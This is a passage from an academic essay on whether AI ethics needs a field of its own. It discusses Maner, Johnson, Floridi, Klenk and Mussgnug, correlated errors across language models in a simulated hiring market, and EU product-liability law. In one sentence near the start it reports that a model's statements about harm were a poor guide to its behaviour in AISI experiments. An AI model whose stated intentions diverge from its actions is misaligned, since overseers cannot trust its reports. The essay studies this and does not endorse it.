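Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) reply in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that a higher standard for algorithms is justified in some kinds of situation. There are two good reasons to agree. First, engineers can record everything that happens inside a network and run it again with one input changed, which nobody can do with a loan officer, and it is reasonable to ask for more evidence where more is available. Second, people know from long experience roughly how a tired or prejudiced official is likely to go wrong. They have much less experience with AI models, and in the AISI experiments Mythos 5's statements about harm were a poor guide to its behavior.

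None of this justifies requiring a complete explanation of a learned system before anyone may use it. A hospital choosing between a doctor and a network has to compare their actual errors, and the network may be the better choice even if neither can explain its diagnoses. Maner's test would exclude this comparison because the doctor is not a machine, even though the doctor is the most relevant analogue for a system that replaces one.

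### Speed, cheapness and perfect copies

Hidden bias in a lending model may affect everyone who applies to any lender that uses it, whereas a loan officer's hidden prejudice affects the people who come to her desk. Maner did not discuss this case, but three of his examples concern the effects of computers doing familiar things much faster, more cheaply or more exactly.

On 11 September 1986 the Dow Jones share index fell by 86.61 points, about 4.6%. Some traders were using computers to watch for small gaps between the prices of shares and futures, which are contracts to buy shares later at a set price. They could profit by buying whichever was cheaper and selling the other. The gaps were small, so they traded in large volumes, and many traded at once because their programs used the same information. Ordinary investors saw prices falling and sold too. According to the magazine article Maner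 quotes, many analysts thought the computers had accelerated the fall but hadn't started it.

Maner observes that anyone could do the arithmetic on a scratch pad, but the opportunity would be gone before they finished. Speed therefore made this kind of trading possible, but the underlying problem is older, since investors panicked together in 1929 without computers.

In Maner's example of cheapness, a bank's programmer steals half a cent a month from each of 100,000 accounts and makes $6,000 a year. No customer loses more than six cents a year. Maner calls this "a kind of stealing that requires no taking", because nobody would miss so small a sum. But a grocer with a rigged scale also takes a trivial amount from each customer that adds up to a worthwhile sum. The scale is a machine but not a computer, and most people would judge the programmer and the grocer alike, so this looks like a satisfactory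 analogue by Maner's definition.

His example of copying has a similar weakness. Someone who copies a program illegally gets a perfect copy, and the owner still has the original. Maner concludes that equating this with shoplifting is a mistake, and he is right that it matters whether the owner loses anything. He rejects the photocopier as an analogy because its copies get worse with each generation, but the printing press is a better one. A pirate edition of a novel gives readers the whole text while the author keeps the manuscript, and people were arguing about the ethics of such editions centuries before software.

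Perfect copying raises a problem for AI besides ownership, because every copy of a model has the same defects. Carmakers face something similar when they recall every car with a faulty part. But cars from different manufacturers usually have different faults, and it is less clear that AI models from different developers do. Maner raised a similar worry when he warned that most investors might one day use trading programs with "very similar algorithms" and destabilise the market together.

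### When different models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often different models make the same mistakes. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and those of 349 models to 12,032 questions from another. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong. The average pair agreed on 60% of these questions on the first leaderboard, where random choice among the wrong answers would have produced agreement on a third. On the second, the average pair agreed on 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choice.

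Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The models date from 2025 or earlier, but this pattern gives little reason to expect better ones to make more varied mistakes.

Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are tempting and people would often agree on them too. A comparison with people would be more informative. Kim and colleagues cite one by Wenger and Kenett, who found that language models' responses to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do.

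They also simulated a job market. Each firm ranked the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each firm used a language model picked at random from a set, around 20% of applicants got no interview. If every firm used the same model, 75% would get none, because the same quarter would get all the interviews.

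Some of this exclusion may be deserved, since an unsuitable applicant should rank low everywhere. Kim and colleagues also cite an argument that applicants can benefit on average when firms use the same model, because those with several offers have more choice. That would do little to help a good applicant whom every model underrates for the same bad reason.

### When a difference of degree matters morally

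An applicant who is unfairly rejected once can apply elsewhere, but twenty rejections with the same cause may keep her out of an occupation. That is a much more serious harm, even though each rejection is like the others. Opacity makes it harder to notice, because each firm sees only its own decisions and may not be able to explain even those.

A difference of degree can therefore matter a great deal without requiring a new moral principle. Competition law, for example, forbids a dominant company from doing some things that a small one may do.

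Maner could reasonably cite the hiring case in support of his weaker view, because computing has changed the old problem of unfair selection enough to require separate study. He might also cite it for the stronger view, since no other kind of machine has shut people out of a whole job market in this way. The closest comparison is an employers' blacklist, which his test excludes because it is not a machine. A blacklist also differs because somebody draws it up on purpose, while in the hiring case every firm may be choosing its software in good faith.

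Johnson would probably call the case a new species of unfairness or harm, and the choice between the two would matter. If people treat it as unfairness by an employer, each firm can reply that its model selects good candidates on the whole, and the excluded applicant has nobody to complain about. Pollution is a more useful comparison. One car's exhaust does little damage, but governments limit it because of the damage all cars do together. Similarly, a regulator could examine rejections across a whole job market, not just firm by firm.

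The results of Kim and colleagues suggest that making firms buy their models from different suppliers would help less than one might expect. Having a second model check the first has a similar weakness. When the researchers used one model to grade others, it tended to overrate those less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

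## Whether AI ethics should be a field of its own

The sixth and highest of Maner's levels of justification for studying computer ethics requires new and transformed problems that are numerous and coherent enough to define a field. In 1996 he admitted that computer ethics had not reached that level, writing that after fifteen years its scholars still lacked "a critical mass of self-defining core issues". In his 1999 revision, he changed fifteen years to twenty and left the rest of the sentence unchanged.

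In 1996 Maner offered several explanations. The field was young, and its subject changed whenever the technology did. Teachers relied on contrived dilemmas that nobody could resolve, which made progress look impossible. People had also counted any wrongdoing that happened to involve a computer as computer ethics.

### Scalpels, cars and locomotives

The computer scientist Donald Gotterbarn had made this last complaint in 1991, in a line Mussgnug (2025) quotes in *Technology as uncharted territory*. If a story belongs to computer ethics just because someone in it uses a computer, Gotterbarn said, then robbing a person with a scalpel is a problem of medical ethics. He wanted to limit the field to the conduct of computer professionals. Floridi and Sanders object that privacy and software copyright affect everyone. His supporters could reply that everyone in an information society is some kind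 of computer professional, but that would make the word "professional" meaningless.

The philosopher Gary Jason opposed having a field of computer ethics at all. In *On the Nonexistence of Computer Ethics* (1990), he distinguished the subjects of philosophy from the things that merely prompt it. A cheeseburger might lead someone to wonder how he knows that the bread will nourish him and not poison him, but this is the old problem of induction, and a hot dog could have raised it too. Car crashes can raise questions about evil or the mind, but nobody wants a "Philosophy of Automobiles", because plane crashes and falls raise the same questions.

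Jason treats liability for software in the same way. If a bug gives a cancer patient an overdose of radiation, the question is whether to blame the hospital, the computer company or the programmer. He compares this with a parked car that rolls over a bystander because its defective emergency brakes fail. The owner, the dealer or the manufacturer might be liable, and Jason calls such questions "purely legal".

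Jason's test is fairer than Maner's in one respect, because it allows substitutes for the computer that aren't machines. But he is too quick to call the question of liability "purely legal". A judge may be able to look up who is liable under the present law, but legislators deciding what the law should be have to ask who could have prevented the harm and who can fairly bear its cost. Those are moral questions, whether the harm involves brakes or software. Jason's argument also counts against every other kind of applied ethics, which he seems happy to accept. A hospital that needs advice on when to switch off a ventilator will still want people who know about both ethics and ventilators, whatever they call their subject.

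Maner ended his 1996 paper with a puzzle he took from Gotterbarn. The printing press, the locomotive, the telephone and the tractor all changed society, yet there is no Locomotive Ethics, so why should there be computer ethics? He gave no answer, and he dropped the puzzle in 1999.

Part of the answer may be that a locomotive does one job. Railway companies, engineers and legislators could deal with its problems among themselves. Computers came into hospitals, banks and armies at about the same time, and no single profession was in charge of them. Philosophers have since written a good deal about the ethics of cars, mostly self-driving ones.

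### Whether a field needs a subject of its own

Floridi and Sanders found an error in Maner's reasoning. Maner says that computer ethics can be a separate field only if it has a unique domain, looks for one, and concludes that the field deserves to exist. But meeting a necessary condition does not show that the field should exist. If Maner instead claimed that a unique domain is sufficient for a separate field, his argument would be valid, but its premise would be harder to believe.

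Floridi and Sanders also deny that a field needs a unique topic. Environmental ethics, for example, shares the topic of the value of life with other disciplines, but may differ from them in its methods or aims. They think a distinctive problem may need only an adaptation of old theories, as abortion might in medical ethics. Johnson had suggested that answering the uniqueness question might settle whether a new field was needed, but if Floridi and Sanders are right, the answer does not settle that either way.

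They thought it was better to ask what computer ethics could do for the rest of ethics. Their answer was a theory called information ethics, in which everything that exists counts as information and has at least a slight moral claim not to be damaged. They conceded that the theory is of no immediate use for specific problems. It also implies that someone who deletes a file wrongs the file, at least slightly, which few people believe.

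### The case for a separate AI ethics

Recent definitions of AI ethics do not require the field to have a unique domain. In a 2024 article in *American Philosophical Quarterly*, Lambrecht and Moreno propose to count a research question as AI ethics if it is novel, or if it applies existing ethics and has become newly important because of AI. They hope that a clear definition will keep the field from being diluted and make it harder for companies to use ethics for publicity.

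Lambrecht and Moreno's definition is broader than Maner's later view. In 1976 Maner included problems that computers aggravated, transformed or created, but by 1996 he had dropped those that computers only aggravated. The definition's second condition readmits many of these, since a problem can become more important simply by getting bigger. This condition alone would not keep the field small, because AI has given new importance to questions about unemployment, electricity supply and school essays, many of which do not need a specialist in AI.

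In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, his introduction to the same issue of the journal, Floridi (2024) sorts problems into three groups very close to Maner's: exacerbated, renewed and unprecedented. He counts copyright and intellectual property as unprecedented, whereas Maner and Johnson had both treated ownership as an old issue that computers had changed.

Floridi can point to new facts, because AI models learn from copyrighted works and produce works with no obvious human author. But the US Supreme Court faced a similar question in 1884, when it had to decide whether a photograph of Oscar Wilde had an author or was just the product of a machine. It ruled for the photographer, who had chosen the pose, the costume and the lighting. The comparison works fairly well for someone who directs an image generator closely, but less well for someone who types a one-line prompt.

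Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, argues that a technology justifies a separate field of ethics only if it has a morally important feature that related technologies lack. Neither novelty alone nor predictions about what the technology will become can justify one. For generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, he proposes that this feature is people's tendency to experience its output as if a person had made it, even when they know otherwise.

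Klenk uses this feature to explain how generative AI affects four familiar concerns: responsibility, privacy, bias, and alienation and exploitation. It can make each one worse in some ways and better in others. People may tell a patient-sounding chatbot more than is wise, but someone who is ashamed to talk to another person may find it a relief to talk to a chatbot. Maner's three categories don't cover problems that computers ease, although he gives an example of one himself when he describes a paralysed person who can operate a computer.

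Klenk also says that three groups of questions, about authorship, relationships with machines, and influence, lack clear analogues "in earlier discussions of AI". This is a much weaker claim than Maner's stronger view that some issues arise nowhere else, but it is still doubtful for relationships. In 1976, the year Maner named computer ethics, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described how his secretary had asked him to leave the room while she typed to ELIZA, a simple conversation program he had written in the 1960s.

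The hardest of Klenk's cases to find an analogy for is the grief some users feel when a company updates a chatbot they have become attached to. Human friends change too, but no company can alter them overnight. Still, the company's duties may be familiar, since therapists also encourage people to depend on them and are not supposed to drop a patient without warning.

The feature Klenk identifies makes the ethics of generative AI reasonably coherent, but not the ethics of AI as a whole. Lending and hiring systems lack this feature because people don't mistake them for friends. Klenk also sets aside the risks of superintelligence.

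### If machines had an ethics of their own

Johnson thought that traditional theories, properly applied, would be enough. In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) describes a possible future in which they might not be enough. Metaethics asks what morality is, for example whether moral claims can be true. Lu thinks that AI ethics has so far raised few original metaethical questions, because it is the ethics of the people who design and use AI.

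This would change if AI systems had an ethics of their own. For Lu, that requires being able to work out moral principles, intend to act on them, and revise them when they conflict. People could then ask how human morality looks to such a machine, and whether theories designed for human morality apply to its morality too.

Lu supports the idea by comparing two game-playing programs. When Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers attributed its success to massive calculation and rules that people had supplied. They credited AlphaGo with insight into Go because it found strategies that professionals then studied and adopted. Lu suggests that people might similarly come to see a machine's moral reasoning as its own.

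One weakness in the comparison is that ethics has no score, as Go does. Everyone can see who won a game of Go, so a strange move that keeps winning must be a good one. But if a machine reached a surprising moral conclusion, people would have to judge it by the principles they already had, much as Johnson said they would judge visitors from outer space.

New metaethical questions would not show that Johnson was wrong about principles either. Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether moral claims can be true, while most have agreed that fraud is wrong.

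### The case for using existing norms

Mussgnug believes that treating the moral questions AI raises as new can do harm. He traces this habit from Moor's defence of computer ethics, through debates about the internet, to the lists of AI principles that governments and companies have published. One survey he cites covers 200 such documents.

His argument builds on Helen Nissenbaum's concept of contextual integrity, the idea that each social setting has its own norms about who may share what information. A therapist may discuss a patient with a supervisor but not with an advertiser. Mussgnug extends the idea to professional standards in general. Such norms can be wrong, but they often reflect long experience, so anyone who breaks one owes a justification.

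His main example is mental health care. Companies offer chatbots as something comparable to therapy and then share what users tell them, sometimes for advertising. Even Crisis Text Line, a nonprofit, drew criticism for sharing users' data with a for-profit company it had created. Diagnosis raises a similar problem. A psychiatrist rules out other conditions and considers whether an early label might harm the patient. Software that finds statistical signs of a disorder does neither, and people may arrive at a clinic already convinced of what they have. Psychiatry's existing moral principles are enough to show what is wrong in these cases.

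Mussgnug thinks AI ethics can make this neglect worse in two ways. It directs attention to inventing principles instead of learning the existing ones. It also makes medicine's norms look like something AI developers may choose to import, when those norms already bind anyone who offers medical help.

He is right about the norms, but his case studies do not show that AI ethics had much to do with the neglect, because they describe what developers did without tracing it to anything ethicists wrote. Companies have a financial reason to sell users' data whether or not they believe AI raises new moral questions.

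The privacy example also partly supports Moor. The main US law on medical privacy covers health providers, insurers and the firms that work for them, so many chatbot companies fall outside it. The moral norm is old, but somebody has to work out how to extend the law to these companies.

Mussgnug sets artificial general intelligence aside, granting that it might require people to rethink their norms. He discusses general-purpose models, which have become much more important since he wrote. He says that people also move between work, church and politics and follow the norms of each, so we should ask the same of a model. This is reasonable, but a person usually knows which setting she is in, while it can be unclear which setting a model is in. Someone who tells a chatbot that he can't sleep may want it to act as a doctor, a friend or a storyteller, and each role has different norms.

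### Who would work in the field

Mussgnug suspects that seeing AI as new territory appeals to ethicists because it lets them advise hospitals and banks without knowing much about either. Frank (2024) likewise asks in *Uses and Abuses of AI Ethics* who counts as an AI ethicist and what qualifications one should have.

Whether AI ethics should be a field of its own is not yet settled. Ratti, in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, a draft from 2025, observes that clinical ethics has standard training and recognised professional roles, while AI ethics has grown too quickly to develop them. He thinks the name covers three kinds of work. Some people judge what AI systems do by existing moral and political commitments, which takes philosophy or law but little technical knowledge. Others build values into the systems and need to understand both the engineering and how companies make decisions. A third group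 studies how AI and the practices around it change each other. Ratti argues that critics often blame one group for not doing another's job, for instance when they complain that general principles do not tell engineers what to build.

One of his examples shows what a specialist might contribute. A widely used American system estimated patients' health risks from past spending on their care. That method works only for people who can get care, and the system rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients.

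An expert on American health care might have noticed the mistake, and so might someone who had seen it in another field. Mussgnug describes a similar mistake in aid work, where models estimate poverty from satellite images and phone records. Developers often fail to check that the figures these models predict are good measures of poverty. He points out that social scientists have long known how to check their measures, and that AI ethicists who recommend this are rediscovering old knowledge. He is right, but someone still has to bring that knowledge to the hospital. When the same mistake occurs in medicine and in aid, it is useful to have people who study AI in both, even if the moral principle is old.

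### The Law of the Horse

Lawyers had the same argument about the internet. Frank Easterbrook, an American appeals court judge, told a conference in 1996 that "cyberlaw" made no more sense as a subject than the law of the horse. Courts decide many cases over horse sales, kicks, racing licences and veterinary care. He said a course that collected them would be shallow, and that students would do better to learn the general law of property, contracts and torts and apply it to horses. He also warned that legislators are especially likely to make mistakes when a technology is changing fast.

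Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, replied in 1999 that the study of cyberspace could teach lawyers something general. Law controls behaviour alongside social norms, prices and what he called architecture, which is how the physical or digital world is built. A shopkeeper can see that a customer is a child, but websites in the 1990s had no way to detect this unless someone changed the software. Programmers were therefore making decisions that worked like laws, and governments could regulate people by regulating code.

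This is a better defence of a specialism than Maner's, because it does not depend on cyberspace being unique. Like Floridi and Sanders, Lessig asked what the special case could teach everyone else. His lesson needs some adjustment for learned systems, because a programmer can write a rule that blocks a web page, but training a model to refuse a request only makes refusal more likely.

The European Union has used both general and special law. Under an old general rule, manufacturers must pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. The EU's 2024 product liability directive extends this rule to software, including AI. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so courts have yet to test it. Judges must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a product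 was defective or that the defect caused the harm, the claimant need only show that the unproven point is likely. Judges must then presume it unless the defendant disproves it. Jason's radiation patient could claim from the software's maker under these rules without showing that anyone had been careless.

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, is a law specifically about AI. It entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans some uses and requires documentation and data checks for others it classes as high-risk. Mussgnug cites it as an example of the urge to invent new rules for a whole technology, and prefers Britain's approach of regulating AI by context. But the two approaches differ less than he suggests, because the Act defines high-risk systems largely by context, such as hiring, education and credit.

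The combination makes sense. After an accident, a court can often apply a general rule about defective products because it has a particular harm to examine, but inspectors trying to prevent accidents need to know what to look for in a particular kind of machine. The European Commission did propose a separate directive on liability for AI in 2022, but withdrew it in 2025.

### When the policy vacuum fills up

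Moor justified computer ethics by the lack of adequate policies. Laws of this kind create a difficulty for his argument because they supply policies and so might seem to leave ethicists with less to do. However, new uses of AI will open new gaps in policy, and the laws themselves also create work for ethicists.

Some problems in AI ethics come from conflicts between rules, which Maner had already given as a reason not to rely on policy vacuums. To find out whether a hiring model discriminates by race, a company may need to know applicants' race, but European data protection law restricts the use of that information. The AI Act therefore allows providers of high-risk systems to use it under strict conditions when they need it to detect and correct bias. Lawmakers had to decide how much privacy to give up for greater fairness, and filling a policy vacuum would not have settled that.

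Legislators must also decide who carries out each duty. One company may collect the data, another train the model, a third build a product with it and a fourth use that product to choose employees. A duty to correct biased data achieves nothing if it falls on a company that cannot see the data. The AI Act places most duties for high-risk systems on the provider, who controls whether the system reaches the market and can demand information from suppliers.

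Other work for AI ethics comes from people who look for ways around existing rules. A developer who studies a legal ban and designs a manipulative product to fall just outside it is responding to a policy, not working in a policy vacuum.
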